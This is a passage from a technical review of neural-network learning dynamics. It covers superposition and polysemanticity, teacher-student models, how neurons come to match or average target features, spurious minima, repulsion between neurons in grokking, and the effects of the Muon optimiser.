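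### Features that never occur together

A reader of the forum post objected that the result probably depends heavily on the training data, because no example contains two active features. If features sometimes occurred together, two features on one neuron would partly cancel, and the error would push them apart. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero if features occurred together often enough and training lasted long enough. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the data matter, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so they expected the winner-take-all process to dominate most of the time. They had not tested how the number of shared neurons changes when features occur together more often.

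Each position is plausible for different feature frequencies. If two independent features are each active in 1 per cent of examples, both are active in only 1 in 10,000. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that regularisation or gradient noise can outweigh such a weak incentive to separate features.

Timing should matter too. Once the penalty has reduced all of a spare neuron's weights to zero, it contributes nothing to the output and has no gradient from the reconstruction error. Gradient flow can't make those weights nonzero again, even if two features that share another neuron start to interfere. Joint activation therefore has to separate the features while the spare neurons still have nonzero weights.

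The L1 penalty is another limitation because it is not the main reason neurons have a special role in modern networks. Lecomte and colleagues later found that neural noise can also cause incidental polysemanticity. Other kinds of sharing may be harmless for different reasons. For example, two features might never occur in the same context, so later layers could use the context to distinguish them.

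### Storing examples instead of features

The amount of room a model needs depends on what it stores, and a model trained on little data may store something other than the features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, 2023) trained the original toy model on datasets of different sizes. The model had 10,000 features but only two hidden dimensions, and each feature was active in one example in 1,000. They rescaled every example to length one.

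With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The model had stored the data points in superposition, giving each of the T examples 2/T of a dimension. With thousands of examples, it arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. For training sets between these sizes, the error on new examples rose before it fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

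A small dataset contains little information about individual features. Among 100 examples, about 90 per cent of the features never appear. Most of the others appear only once, in an example with about nine other features, so the model has no evidence that these are separate properties. In a follow-up published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that the model began to learn features once each had appeared about ten times, whatever the sparsity. Changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. The pattern was less clear in models with more hidden dimensions.

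Two dimensions are far too few for 10,000 features, so the features here have to share. But even a layer with a dimension for every feature may not have ample room, because it may not have a dimension for every training example. A stored data point can take up space that a feature would otherwise use. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the model stored that example alongside four features, in place of the fifth.

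### Shared neurons and overlapping directions

Rotating two orthogonal features also makes neurons polysemantic, but leaves the features orthogonal. In a benign collision, the two features point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, even though orthogonal directions were available.

Shi and colleagues separate these cases by measuring directions rather than neurons. A colliding pair can meet their definition of superposition even when the layer has more dimensions than features, because the two directions overlap and a decoder can still recover both features. They therefore add the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that a decoder can recover, divided by the number of dimensions. Only a value above one shows that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

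How well a colliding feature can be recovered depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider two independent on-or-off features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. If each is on 1 per cent of the time, a ReLU decoder recovers about 99 per cent of its variance. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

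According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, dictionary-learning methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition. Their success is therefore not evidence that the model has too few dimensions for its features.

### What spare width guarantees

If there are at least as many dimensions as features, orthogonal directions allow perfect reconstruction, so overlapping directions can at best match them. Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit as how much overlap reduces error compared with the best orthogonal directions in the same number of dimensions. When there is room for every feature, this benefit is zero if the decoder can undo the overlap and negative if it can't. They note that spare width alone doesn't determine the benefit.

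Nor does spare width alone make orthogonal directions the only best solution. In the toy model, that depends on which features occur together. Suppose every combination of feature values can occur. When all the features are active, every output has to be positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and perfect reconstruction requires

W^T W x = x

for all such x. This is possible only if W^T W is the identity, so the directions must be orthogonal and have length one. If features only ever occur alone, unit-length directions with no acute angles between them are enough.

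A very small L1 penalty on the hidden activations then selects among these solutions:

| Training examples | Best solutions without the penalty | Best solutions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One active feature each | Length one, no acute angles | One neuron per feature, but two features can share a neuron with opposite signs |
| Usually one active feature, but every combination occurs | Length one, all at right angles | A separate neuron for each feature |

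Only the bottom right-hand case in the table rules out shared neurons, and it requires suitable data and a reason to prefer individual neurons, as well as enough width. Even for that case, the table describes the best solutions, not the ones that training reaches.

### Splitting neurons

Training can fail to find a solution in which features have separate neurons, even when sharing neurons makes the network less accurate. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a network with eight ReLU neurons on a logical task with 32 inputs. The inputs formed eight groups of four, called clauses, and the correct answer was "true" if all four inputs in at least one clause were on.

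Eight neurons are enough to solve this task exactly, with one for each clause. For example, the neuron ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 − 3) outputs 1 when all four inputs of the first clause are on and 0 otherwise. But the trained network had clear weight patterns for only four of the clauses and got 78.7 per cent of test examples right.

Kong and colleagues then split each neuron in two and gave each half a different set of inputs. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, and continued training. For comparison, they trained the original network further.

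| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight neurons, not split | 78.7 per cent |
| Split at random | 88.7 per cent |
| Split so that each clause stays together | 99.4 per cent |

Random splitting helps because two whole clauses rarely end up in the same part of a neuron. If each neuron is split into α parts and each clause has k inputs, the probability that all 2k inputs of two clauses fall in one particular part is about α^(−2k). There are α parts, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about α^(2k−1). With two parts and four inputs per clause, this factor is 2⁷, or 128.

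However, random splits can also separate the inputs of a single clause. If eight neurons are each split independently into equal halves, around 40 per cent of clauses would have no half-neuron that receives all four inputs. This may explain part of the gap between random splitting and splitting by clause.

The gains did not come only from having more neurons, because networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse when the parts of a neuron were allowed to share inputs. Kong and colleagues also found that the average cosine between the neurons' weight vectors fell as accuracy rose. This is weaker and less direct evidence of separation than the recovery of the missing clauses, because parts with no inputs in common are orthogonal by construction.

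Splitting also improved image classifiers, including one trained together with the layers that supplied its inputs. On images, random splits did about as well as splits based on groups of related inputs, possibly because the grouping method didn't find the true features. The gains shrank as the networks got wider, unless the number of image classes also grew. Kong and colleagues take this as support for the superposition hypothesis, in which a shortage of neurons causes the interference. But in the eight-clause task, the original network had a neuron available for every clause, so training, rather than a lack of room, caused its failure.

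## When neurons match separate targets and when they settle on the average (2018 to 2025)

To study how training assigns neurons to features, theorists train a student network to copy a teacher network whose features they have chosen themselves.

### A teacher with known directions

In the standard version of this teacher-student setting, the teacher is a sum of k terms:

f*(x) = σ(v_1 · x) + … + σ(v_k · x)

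Each v_j is a fixed unit vector, called a target. The student is a sum of n neurons of the same form, with input weights w_1 to w_n. Each input coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution. The student receives only the inputs and the teacher's outputs, but a theorist who knows the targets can track the overlap u_j = w · v_j between any neuron's weights w and any target v_j. If w has length one, an overlap of 1 means the neuron matches the target.

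These overlaps between neurons and input directions also determine the feature directions in the hidden layer. Before the nonlinearity, target v_j has the feature direction (w_1 · v_j, …, w_n · v_j). If the targets are orthogonal and each neuron specialises by matching a different one, the features are orthogonal too. If all the neurons point along the average of the targets, all the features share one direction and later layers cannot separate them.

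Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, made this setting solvable by simplifying the loss. The squared error expands to

½(f* − f)² = ½f*² − f* f + ½f²

The first term doesn't depend on the student, and the second lowers the loss when the student agrees with the teacher. The third contains the products of different student neurons' outputs and is the only term through which the neurons interact. The correlation loss keeps only the second term, so each neuron moves independently of the others. Because larger weights would always lower this loss, the model fixes the length of every w_i at one.

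### How a nonlinearity breaks the symmetry

In a linear network, the hidden layer can rotate freely, so no neuron has a reason to prefer one target. A nonlinearity can remove this freedom, but not every nonlinearity does. For bell-curve inputs, it helps to write σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are versions of x, x², x³ and so on, adjusted so that they are uncorrelated with each other. The first three are x, (x² − 1)/√2 and (x³ − 3x)/√6. If student and teacher both use the polynomial of degree p, a neuron's correlation with the teacher is

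u_1^p + u_2^p + … + u_k^p

For orthogonal targets, gradient flow on this correlation gives, up to a constant factor,

du_j/dt = u_j^(p−1) − u_j (u_1^p + … + u_k^p)

The first term is the pull of target j. The second keeps the weights at length one and shrinks all the overlaps in the same proportion, so it has no effect on their ratios. With two orthogonal targets and a neuron that starts with overlaps of 0.2 and 0.1, the degree decides the outcome:

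| Degree | Correlation on one target | Correlation on the average | Final overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.89, 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 1, 0 |

A linear term pulls the neuron equally towards both targets, so it ends up halfway between them. With a quadratic term, the pull towards each target is proportional to the neuron's overlap with it, so overlaps that start in a ratio of 2 to 1 stay in that ratio. The sum of the squared overlaps is the squared length of w's projection onto the targets' plane, which doesn't change when w rotates within that plane. The cubic term is the first to break this symmetry. Its pull grows with the square of the overlap, so the larger overlap grows proportionally faster than the smaller one.

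At the start, the larger overlap grows at a rate of 0.038 and the smaller at 0.009. The whole path can be calculated:

| Time | Overlap with target 1 | Overlap with target 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 23 |

The second overlap also grows at first. It falls only once the first overlap is so large that the length constraint leaves little room for anything else.

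Apart from the common shrinkage, each overlap follows du/dt = u², so its reciprocal falls at a constant rate. The reciprocals start at 5 and 10, and the one that starts at 5 reaches zero first, so the neuron aligns with the nearest target. This can take a long time because a random neuron in d dimensions starts with overlaps of about 1/√d. A cubic term takes a time of about √d to produce a visible overlap from there, compared with about log d for a quadratic term.

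Şimşek and colleagues proved that a neuron converges to its nearest target for any number of orthogonal targets, if σ has no linear or quadratic part. The proof assumes that all overlaps start positive, unless σ is even. They expect one positive overlap to be enough. The reciprocals confirm this for a purely cubic σ, since a negative overlap only shrinks towards zero and the neuron still converges to the target with the largest positive overlap.

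### How many neurons cover all the targets

If every neuron goes to its nearest target, the starting weights determine which target each neuron matches. By symmetry, a random neuron is equally likely to start nearest to any of the k targets. Matching all k targets is then the coupon-collector problem, in which someone buys packets that each contain one of k coupons at random until they have a full set.

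The probability that no neuron matches a given target is (1 − 1/k)^n, which is at most e^(−n/k). The probability that at least one of the k targets is unmatched is therefore at most k e^(−n/k). With n = (1 + ε) k ln k neurons, this bound equals k^(−ε), so when k is large, slightly more than k ln k neurons are enough to match every target with high probability.

| Targets | Neurons | Expected number of targets missed |
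|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 69 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 |
| 100 | 461 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 921 | 0.01 |

The middle row for each k has k ln k neurons, which still leaves about one target uncovered on average. A constant number of neurons per target isn't enough as k grows. With four per target, for example, each target has a 2 per cent chance of having no neuron, so a student with 400 neurons would miss about two of 100 targets.

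Good coverage also makes duplicates unavoidable. With 461 neurons and 100 targets, about 94 targets have two or more neurons. These collisions are the reverse of those behind incidental polysemanticity, because here each neuron is matched to a feature rather than each feature to a neuron.

Under the correlation loss, nothing moves a surplus neuron to an uncovered target. Şimşek and colleagues illustrated this with ten neurons and two orthogonal targets, starting every neuron closer to the same target. From this start, the neurons never learned the other target with the correlation loss, but they did with squared error, because it makes neurons repel each other through their shared output.

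### Targets that overlap

Now suppose that the targets are not orthogonal and that every pair has the same positive overlap β. A neuron pointing in the average direction of the k targets has the same overlap m with each of them, where m² = (1 + (k − 1)β)/k, so all the pulls balance. The neuron stays there only if gradient descent turns it back after a slight rotation.

Turn it by a small angle θ within the space spanned by the targets. Its overlaps become m cos θ + δ_j sin θ, where the δ_j sum to zero and their squares sum to 1 − β. For a nonlinearity of degree p, the correlation changes by approximately

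(p/2) m^(p−2) θ² [(p − 1)(1 − β) − (1 + (k − 1)β)]

The first part of the bracket is the gain from moving closer to some targets, and the second is the loss from leaving the direction they have in common. If the bracket is positive, the average is a saddle point that neurons can leave. If it is negative, the average is a local minimum of the loss. The switch happens at

β = (p − 2)/(k + p − 2)

This is the threshold c/(c + k) of Şimşek and colleagues, with c = p − 2. For a cubic, c is 1 and the threshold is 1/(k + 1):

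| Targets | Threshold overlap | Angle between targets | Correlation on the average | Correlation on one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 70.5° | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 84.8° | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 89.4° | 0.28 | 1.00 |

With 100 targets, an overlap of one hundredth is enough, because the pulls along the common direction add up. The sum of 100 orthogonal targets has a squared length of 100, and at the threshold overlap the squared length is 198.

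The last two columns show that with ten or more targets, a neuron on the average does much worse at the threshold than one on a single target. Neurons can get stuck at the average, though one that starts close enough to a single target may avoid it. In simulations with two targets, neurons began to converge to the average at an overlap close to the calculated threshold, but not exactly at it. When the overlap was fixed at 0.2 or 0.3, adding enough targets made neurons converge to the average instead of a single target.

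Extra neurons don't help if random starts lead to the average, because each neuron moves independently and all of them end up there. Higher degrees help a little. A quartic (c = 2) raises the threshold for ten targets from 0.091 to 0.167. If σ mixes several degrees, the average is a saddle point below the threshold for the lowest degree and a minimum above the threshold for the highest. Between those thresholds, whether it is a saddle point or a minimum depends on the coefficients.

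The theorem requires equal, positive overlaps. Random directions in high dimensions also overlap slightly, but these overlaps can be positive or negative, so their pulls don't add up in the same way.

### ReLU neurons and linear terms

These thresholds don't apply to ReLU networks, because the ReLU has a linear part. Li, Wu and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) that under the correlation loss, the average is the only global minimum for any number of ReLU targets at equal angles of up to 90°, or up to 127.5° for two targets. With two orthogonal targets, a ReLU neuron of length one has a correlation of 0.76 with the teacher if it points along the average and 0.66 if it matches one target, so the loss favours merging the two features.

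However, this result is specific to inputs from a single Gaussian centred on zero. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) considers inputs drawn from several Gaussian clusters, with certain orthogonality conditions on the features. If the hidden weights start small and the output weights start at zero, a random ReLU neuron specialises almost surely. This happens early in training, while the neurons barely interact. So the data can be enough to make a ReLU network separate features without repulsion between neurons.

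### Finding the subspace before the targets

A quadratic term can make it much easier for a neuron to match one of several orthogonal targets, although it can't determine which one. Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, studied teachers with a quadratic term and other terms of degree L or higher, where L is at least 3. They also used the correlation loss to train the neurons' input weights, then fitted the output weights.

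At the start of training, only about k/d of a neuron's squared length lies in the space spanned by the k targets. In the first stage, the quadratic term raises this to a sizeable fraction in a time of about ¼ log(d/k), while leaving the ratios between its overlaps with the targets almost unchanged. In the second stage, the higher-order terms amplify the largest overlap until the neuron matches one target.

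The slow stage then starts from overlaps of about 1/√k instead of 1/√d, which reduces the number of training examples needed from k d^(L−1) to d k^(L−1), ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten targets in 10,000 dimensions and L = 4, that is a reduction from 10¹³ to 10⁷. Most of the proof is about ensuring that noise from the random examples does not reverse the order of the overlaps during the quadratic stage.

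The method relies on targets of equal strength. If one target has a stronger quadratic term, its overlap grows exponentially faster, and Ren and Lee warn that all the neurons can collapse onto it. In the example above, a target 20 per cent stronger would roughly double its lead during the first stage. Under the correlation loss, a target attracts neurons just as strongly after some have matched it, whereas in a linear network, learning the strongest mode removes it from the residual.

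*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes a similar order in very wide students, which learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher first. Single neurons begin to match single targets only after that. For a remaining term of degree r, the largest overlap ω then grows at a rate proportional to ω^(r−1).

### Squared error has its own traps

Squared error restores the interaction between neurons, which stops them from all settling on the average when a better arrangement is nearby. Li and colleagues proved that for two ReLU neurons and two targets at most 90° apart, every point with zero gradient and nonzero weights is either a perfect solution or a saddle point.

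This doesn't extend to larger networks. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained students on orthogonal ReLU targets, with 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes. They found no bad local minima with fewer than six targets, but from six on, training sometimes got stuck:

| Targets | Runs stuck with equally many neurons | Runs stuck with one extra neuron |
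|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 per cent | none |
| 10 | 34.6 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 15 | 80.3 per cent | 10.1 per cent |
| 19 | 93.4 per cent | 49.1 per cent |

With two or more extra neurons, no run got stuck in students of up to 20 neurons.

A run that seems stuck might only be moving very slowly, so the end points were checked with exact arithmetic. If the gradient at a point is almost zero, the loss curves upwards in every direction, and the curvature can't change too quickly nearby, there must be a true local minimum close by. This gave a computer-assisted proof that bad minima exist for 6 to 20 targets when there are as many neurons as targets.

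Even so, training with squared error matches neurons to separate targets far more often than chance would. If ten neurons each picked one of ten targets at random, as they do under the correlation loss with a cubic σ, they would cover all ten in 0.04 per cent of cases, whereas about 65 per cent of runs with squared error succeeded. The comparison is rough because the nonlinearities differ, but the gap is very large.

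In the smallest bad minimum, five of the six neurons each nearly match a different target, with overlaps of 0.99. The sixth target has no neuron of its own. The five neurons each have an overlap of 0.31 with it, and the remaining neuron points away from it, with an overlap of −0.60. The feature directions in the hidden layer, before the ReLU, are still nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.11 between the sixth target's direction and any of the others. Someone who measured only these angles would conclude that training had successfully separated the features.

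In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found that such minima form families, distinguished by how many neurons point away from their targets. The other neurons adjust to offset the error, which removes the gradient that would turn the misdirected neurons round. Each family has its own loss, and the final losses of 10,000 simulated runs clustered at the predicted values. In simulations with 17 targets, adding a second extra neuron eliminated most of the failures. Extra neurons make families with few misdirected neurons unstable, but families with more misdirected neurons can remain stable.

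### One neuron for several targets

When there are fewer neurons than targets, some merging is inevitable. An earlier paper by Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, examined how a student network trained on squared error divides k orthogonal targets among n neurons. The main case used the activation function erf, which is S-shaped like tanh.

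When n was below about 0.46k, every run ended with n − 1 neurons each copying one target and the last neuron pointing along the average of the remaining targets. With four neurons and eight targets, this arrangement would give three targets a neuron each and leave the other five to share one. When n was above about 0.6k, each neuron approximately copied a different target. Between these values, either outcome was possible, depending on the starting point. ReLU students reached similar arrangements.

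Merging causes surprisingly little error. According to the formula in the paper, a single erf neuron can copy the sum of five orthogonal erf targets with a squared error of 0.072, about 4 per cent of the 1.67 that results from leaving all five out. The error is small because erf is close to linear over most of its inputs, and one neuron can reproduce a sum of linear terms exactly.

### Duplicate neurons and the race between them

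When there are more neurons than targets, several may turn towards the same one. Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, studied what happens to them in ReLU networks trained on two-class problems with cross-entropy. Early in training, neurons that respond to a similar set of examples turn towards a shared direction. If a is the product of the lengths of a neuron's input and output weights, and δ the angle between its input weights and the shared direction, then

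da/dt = g a cos δ

where g measures how much error remains to be explained. Two neurons with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 therefore grow at different exponential rates. If g is 1 and the angles hardly change, the first is 55 times further ahead after 10 units of time. As the leading neurons solve the task, g falls for the whole group, so the others never catch up.

Pinson suggests that this explains "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone from their original starting weights. In the experiments, a neuron's initial angle to its shared direction predicted much of its final size.

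One test used 250 neurons and 200 small photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. Pinson trained the network from very small weights, then merged all neurons whose weight vectors had a cosine of at least 0.999 with one another. This left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1 per cent. With a more usual starting scale, or with 2,000 photographs, neurons aligned less and merging them did affect the loss. Near-exact duplicates seem to depend on small starting weights and a simple task.

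Duplicate neurons don't always differ much in size. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) compares two networks, each with eight student neurons, that start out computing the same function but divide the scale differently between input and output weights. In one, all eight neurons learned the teacher's direction and contributed equally. In the other, one neuron matched the teacher, while the other seven never reached the teacher's direction and their contributions faded to zero. The imbalance between the layers therefore affects how many neurons end up representing a feature, as well as the angles between features.

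### Redundant neurons or merged features

Two neurons with identical directions can mean that one feature has a spare neuron, or that both neurons respond to the same mixture of features. Take three neurons and two orthogonal targets:

| Neurons | Feature direction of target 1 | Feature direction of target 2 | Cosine between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on target 1, one on target 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
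| All three on the average | (0.71, 0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0.71) | 1 |

In both rows, at least two neurons have a cosine similarity of 1, so a single ReLU neuron of the right size could replace them without changing the output. But only the network in the first row keeps the two features apart.

Being able to merge neurons is therefore evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't show that each remaining neuron represents a single feature. Pinson equates alignment to a shared direction with monosemanticity, which holds only if that direction stands for one property. In the photograph task, the early shared directions are differences between sums of images from the two classes, and such a direction could easily blend aeroplanes with cats. Checking this would require comparing the hidden layer's responses to aeroplanes with its responses to cats.

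## Repulsion between neurons in nonlinear networks (2025 to 2026)

With squared error, the interaction between neurons often helps student networks match every target of a teacher, but it does not prevent duplicates. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, wrote out this interaction for two-layer nonlinear networks and found a repulsive term. The repulsion acts between neurons with similar activations, whereas in linear networks it acts between modes.

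The task is modular addition on a clock with M positions. In the main experiment, M is 71, and the network has 2,048 hidden neurons and trains on 2,016 of the 5,041 possible sums. The network groks, meaning that it generalises only long after it has fitted the training sums.

Let F be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per training example and one column f_j per neuron. Y holds the correct answers, V the output weights, and the columns of F and Y have their means subtracted. The residual is R = Y − FV, and training pushes the activations in the direction

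G = R V^T

Column j of G is the push on neuron j.

### From independent to interacting neurons

Tian divides training into three stages. The lazy stage comes first: the hidden weights barely move while the output weights fit the labels using random activations. With weight decay of strength η, the output weights settle at

V = B F^T Y, where B = (F^T F + ηI)^(−1)

This is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Without weight decay, a wide network can fit the training examples exactly, and then R and G both vanish. With weight decay, a small residual remains and continues to change the hidden layer's weights. The network grokked with η = 0.0002 but not with η = 0. Other settings can have the same effect, such as a learning rate large enough for the hidden layer to learn from the residual before it disappears.

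In the independent stage, the activations of different neurons are still nearly uncorrelated. If B is close to a multiple of the identity, and the training examples are also nearly uncorrelated in the hidden layer, G is roughly proportional to Y Y^T F. The push on neuron j then depends only on f_j, and each neuron climbs its own energy function:

E(w) = ½ |Y^T σ(Xw)|²

where X holds the inputs. The energy is high when a neuron's activations correlate strongly with the labels, so it plays the same role as a correlation loss. For squared activations, weights of length one and a training set of all M² sums, Tian found every local maximum. When M is odd, each one is a wave of a single frequency, and all frequencies have the same maximum energy, M/16. A clock with 71 positions has 35 frequencies. A random subset of the sums preserves these maxima if it has at least about M log M examples, up to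 a constant factor. With too little data, neurons can settle on solutions that memorise examples instead.

The independence approximation is hard to justify for the main experiment. The analysis of the lazy stage assumes that no neuron's activations are a linear combination of the others', which is impossible with more neurons than examples. Small overlaps between pairs of neurons don't make B nearly diagonal either, because thousands of them can add up. The very start of training avoids this problem if the output weights start near zero. They first grow in proportion to F^T Y, which makes G proportional to Y Y^T F without any assumption about B.

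Independent neurons in a wide network can cover all the frequencies by chance, so full coverage is not evidence of repulsion. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons with cross-entropy on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended with a single frequency, and together they covered all 11. In their theory, which uses squared activations and small weights, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the initial size and phase of each frequency determine which one dominates. If 512 neurons each picked one of 11 frequencies at random, the expected number of missed frequencies would be about 10⁻²⁰.

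The interactive stage begins when the hidden weights have changed enough for B to matter.

### What the inverse matrix does

Substituting the ridge solution for V gives

G = R Y^T F B

In the independent stage, the columns of F determine the pushes on the neurons. In this stage, the columns of FB determine them instead, and B mixes the neurons.

Take two neurons whose activation vectors have length one and a cosine of 0.9, with η = 0.1. The matrix F^T F + ηI has the rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), and its determinant is 0.40. Its inverse B has the rows (2.75, −2.25) and (−2.25, 2.75). The columns of FB are therefore

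2.75 f_1 − 2.25 f_2 and 2.75 f_2 − 2.25 f_1

Each column contains a large negative multiple of the other neuron's activations, and the cosine between the two columns is −0.68. B multiplies what the neurons have in common by 0.5 and the difference between them by 5.

Stronger weight decay weakens this effect:

| η | Diagonal of B | Off-diagonal of B | Cosine between columns of FB |
|---|---|---|---|
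| 0.01 | 4.81 | −4.28 | −0.88 |
| 0.1 | 2.75 | −2.25 | −0.68 |
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.28 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.86 |

For more than two neurons, Tian first removes from f_j and f_l whatever ridge regression can predict from all the other neurons. Let P be the matrix that does this. Eliminating the other neurons from F^T F + ηI leaves a two-by-two matrix with the entries

α = η + f_j · P f_j, γ = η + f_l · P f_l and β = f_j · P f_l

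and inverting it gives

B_jl = −β / (αγ − β²)

The denominator is always positive, so B_jl has the opposite sign to β. This result, the repulsion theorem, holds for any activation function and any data because it is a fact about inverse matrices.

Whether two neurons attract or repel depends on the similarity that remains after accounting for the other neurons, which can differ in sign from the plain overlap. Suppose f_1 and f_2 have an overlap of 0.3, and a third neuron has an overlap of 0.8 with each of them. With η = 0.1, β is 0.3 − 0.64/1.1 = −0.28 and B_12 is +1.49, so the theorem predicts that f_1 and f_2 attract each other even though their overlap is positive.

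### When the push separates neurons

A negative entry in B does not guarantee that two neurons move apart, because G also depends on the labels. In the example with a cosine of 0.9, suppose the neurons' dot products with a single output y are 0.8 and 0.6. Each neuron would have a positive output weight on its own (0.73 for neuron 1 and 0.55 for neuron 2), but together their weights are 0.85 and −0.15. Neuron 1 already accounts for most of what neuron 2 could contribute, so training pushes f_1 along the residual and f_2 against it.

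A short calculation shows when such pushes reduce the overlap. Ridge regression satisfies F^T R = ηV. If the activations could move freely in the direction G, their overlap would change at the rate

d(f_j · f_l)/dt = (R v_j) · f_l + f_j · (R v_l) = 2η v_j · v_l

where v_j is row j of V, the output weights of neuron j. The overlap falls only if the two neurons' output weights point in opposing directions. In the example, it falls at a rate of 0.026, and the cosine at 0.09.

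If both neurons instead have a dot product of 0.8 with y, B stays the same, but both output weights become 0.4 and the overlap rises at a rate of 0.032. Even the cosine rises slightly. Similar neurons repel each other only to the extent that they relate differently to the labels. As in linear networks, exact duplicates receive identical gradients and stay identical.

Because of the factor η, overlap changes slowly at the weight decay of 0.0002 in Tian's experiment unless the output weights are large. A real neuron's activations also can't change independently across examples, because they all depend on the same few weights.

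### Gradients towards missing frequencies

Tian's next theorem concerns a network that has learned only some of the frequencies, say 20 of 35. The residual then contains only the other 15, and the energy function for any further neuron has local maxima only at those frequencies, so a neuron that has not yet settled will move towards one of them. The theorem covers all finite groups, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies.

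This is the same learning from the residual that makes networks acquire features one after another. It requires squared activations, all M² sums in the training set, and output weights that reproduce the learned frequencies exactly, and it leaves out B.

The theorem is of little use for neurons that have already settled. Suppose a neuron responds to a learned frequency and has a small component of size ε at a missing one. Its energy is proportional to ε⁴, so the push towards the missing frequency is proportional to ε³. At ε = 0.1, the push is a thousandth of what it is at ε = 1. Redundant neurons can therefore stay at learned frequencies for a very long time, even when the network lacks others.

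Tian calculates that 2M − 2 = 140 suitably varied neurons are enough to solve the task exactly for M = 71, if their weights can be complex numbers. The experiment used nearly 15 times as many.

### Muon and the spread of neurons

The choice of optimiser can also affect how neurons divide up the features. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, splits the gradient of each weight matrix into modes and sets all their strengths to one, so weak modes get updates as large as strong ones.

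Tian analysed a model with L orthogonal targets, in which a neuron's overlap with target l grows in proportion to its square, as it does with a cubic nonlinearity. Each neuron converges to the target with the largest initial overlap, weighted by the target's strength. If the neurons are independent, finding all the targets is a coupon-collector problem. For 35 equally strong targets, it takes 145 neurons on average. With Muon, the average is at most

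2^(−a) × 145 + (1 − 2^(−a)) × 35

The number a describes the distribution of the starting overlaps, and a larger a means that they vary less. For a = 2, the bound is 63 neurons.

The proof assumes that each neuron starts training only after all earlier ones have converged. The optimiser keeps one full-sized gradient for every target already learned. Muon then shrinks the new neuron's gradient along those targets by at least half relative to the rest. For instance, a gradient with components of 0.1 along a learned target and 0.1 along a new one becomes roughly 0.09 and 1. In practice, all neurons train at once. The theorem also uses gradients that never fade, but with squared error the gradient along a learned target fades as that target drops out of the residual.

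The experimental support is indirect. Tian compared Muon with Adam on the 71-position clock using relatively few hidden neurons, and Muon reached a lower test loss. Better coverage would produce this result, but the comparison doesn't measure how many neurons learned each frequency.

Spreading out can also be harmful. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied a simplified Muon without momentum. With this optimizer, both layers' weights for a mode in a two-layer linear network grow at a constant rate, so the mode's learned strength grows as t² and reaches its full value s at time √s. Modes of strength 4 and 1 grow together, but the weaker one finishes first, at time 1 rather than 2, which reverses the order under ordinary gradient flow.

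Dragutinović and colleagues then built a network with seven input sources and seven output destinations that share one hidden layer. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 with its own vectors, but the correct answer for a number is always the same. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank four and also got the untrained combinations right. The simplified Muon, which treats all directions equally, fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the others. It used many more directions in the hidden layer and kept apart representations that the sources should have shared.

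Updates like Muon's also make the loss a poor guide to what the hidden layer is doing, because their length doesn't shrink with the gradient. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used updates of this kind, with cross-entropy loss, to train 20 networks to add numbers on a 31-position clock. Over 7,500 updates, each network's training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90 per cent. The share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. This rise shows that the features changed, but not that the neurons moved apart, because the share would be just as high if every neuron computed the same function of the sum.

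### A test of the sign rule

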